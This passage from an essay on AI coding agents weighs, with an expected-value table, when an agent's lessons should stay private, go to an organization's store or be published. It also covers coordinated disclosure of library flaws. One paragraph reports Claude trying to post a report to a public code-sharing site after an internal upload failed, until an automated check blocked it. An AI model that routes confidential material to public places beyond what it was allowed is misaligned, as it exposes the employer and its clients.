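### An expected-value comparison

The expected value of sharing one lesson is

*V* = *kb* − *sm*(1 − *q*)*H* − *c*.

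Here *k* is the number of people it helps, and *b* is the benefit to each. *s* is the chance that the draft contains something confidential, and *m* is the chance that the filter misses it. A human reviewer catches a share *q* of what the filter misses. *H* is the harm from a leak, and *c* is the cost of the review.

The comparison uses these assumptions:

- Each reader saves half an hour worth $30. A public lesson helps 20 outsiders and an internal one helps 3 colleagues.
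- One draft in ten contains a confidential point. For work in public repositories, which produces 30% of lessons, it is one in a hundred.
- The filter misses 27.7% of confidential points, as GPT-5 did in the redaction experiment. It removes what it finds without making the lesson less useful.
- A public leak does $50,000 of harm on average, and an internal one $500.
- A tired reviewer spends two minutes and catches 13.6% of what the filter missed, like Anthropic's testers. A careful one spends five minutes and catches 90%. Their time costs $1 a minute.

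Apart from the filter's miss rate and the tired reviewer's catch rate, the numbers are invented.

| Default | Benefit to others | Expected harm | Review | Net value per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own memory | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask each time, tired reviewer | $600 | $1,197 | $2 | −$599 |
| Ask each time, careful reviewer | $600 | $139 | $5 | $456 |
| Organization only | $90 | $14 | $0 | $76 |
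| Public after filtering | $600 | $1,385 | $0 | −$785 |
| Setting decides | $243 | $51 | $0 | $192 |

Asking before sharing is the best option if the reviewer is careful and the second worst if the reviewer is tired. It does better than letting the setting decide only if the reviewer catches at least about 71% of the confidential points that the filter missed. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that rate, though they were judging commands, not lessons.

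Publishing everything after filtering would also be better than basing the decision on the setting if an average leak cost less than about $13,600, or if a public lesson helped at least 67 outsiders. A warning about a popular library could easily help that many. But the lessons with the most readers tend to be about public software, and a company can publish those without publishing the rest.

The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. If the company publishes everything after filtering, outsiders receive the $600, while the company, its clients and its customers bear the $1,385. An average of $50,000 might also come from many harmless leaks and one that ruins a product launch.

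These results favor a default that depends on whether the repository is private or public. In a private repository, the agent should share technical lessons only through a store that the organization has set up, and only with people who are allowed to see the system the lessons came from. If there is no such store, the agent should keep the lessons in its memory for that user. In a public repository, the agent should publish lessons only if the project invites them, and only those it learned from the public material. The employer can approve narrow kinds of lessons for publication in advance, and the agent can save its other proposals for a weekly review.

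### A security flaw in someone else's library

Suppose the fault in the public library is worse than it looked, and an attacker can use it to crash any service that depends on the library. Every default that allows publication could then do serious damage. A filter would find no secrets or personal data in the lesson. The repository may be public, and a developer without security training may approve the text because it is accurate and useful. Attackers' agents can search a public collection too.

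Security researchers normally handle such flaws through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maintainers, allow time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publish the details. A coding agent should only draft a report and pass it to the company's security team, which can contact the maintainers. The company's shared memory needs only the protective advice, such as which release to avoid. If it also included the steps to cause the crash, a colleague's agent might repeat them in a public bug report.

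The agent may not recognize the flaw as a security problem. If a library mishandles rate-limit replies, that is an ordinary bug when a few requests fail, but a dangerous one when an outsider can make the library retry forever. If the agent can't tell which it is, it should report the flaw privately. That may delay a harmless report by a few days, which is usually better than giving attackers a working method before a fix exists.

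Secrecy can also go on too long. If attackers are already using the flaw, users need a warning immediately, though it can describe the workaround without explaining the attack. If the maintainers don't answer, the security team can turn to a national or industry body that coordinates disclosures. Once a fixed release is out, the company should publish the lesson, because many users will still be running the old version.

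### A public lesson learned on confidential work

In its ordinary form, lesson 1 is entirely about public software, but the agent learned it in the payments company's private repository. A rule based only on where a lesson was learned would keep lesson 1 inside the company, and outsiders would not get the lesson they need most.

Checking where the text is going prevents accidents but doesn't solve this problem either. Claude Code's automated check now determines whether a push (an upload of code changes) is going to a public, private or trusted place. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the check stopped Claude from putting it on a public code-sharing site instead. But such a check would not distinguish a harmless library report from a copied design, since both go from a private project to a public site.

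A better question is whether someone could have learned the lesson from public material alone. The agent can test this by trying to reproduce the fault in fresh code. If it succeeds and the employer permits such reports, it may publish the lesson.

Under the earlier assumptions, moving a lesson from the company's store to the public this way adds about $385 of value, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If another 20% of lessons qualified, the average value of choosing by setting would rise from $192 to about $269, before the cost of the tests.

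A lesson that passes the test may still need the release reviewer's approval, as with the library for Brazilian instant payments. Some lessons will fail because the fault appears only with the company's data or under its load. The agent then can't separate the lesson from the confidential work, and may be wrong about the cause. It should leave the lesson in the company's store and let the employer decide whether to describe the problem privately to the maintainers.
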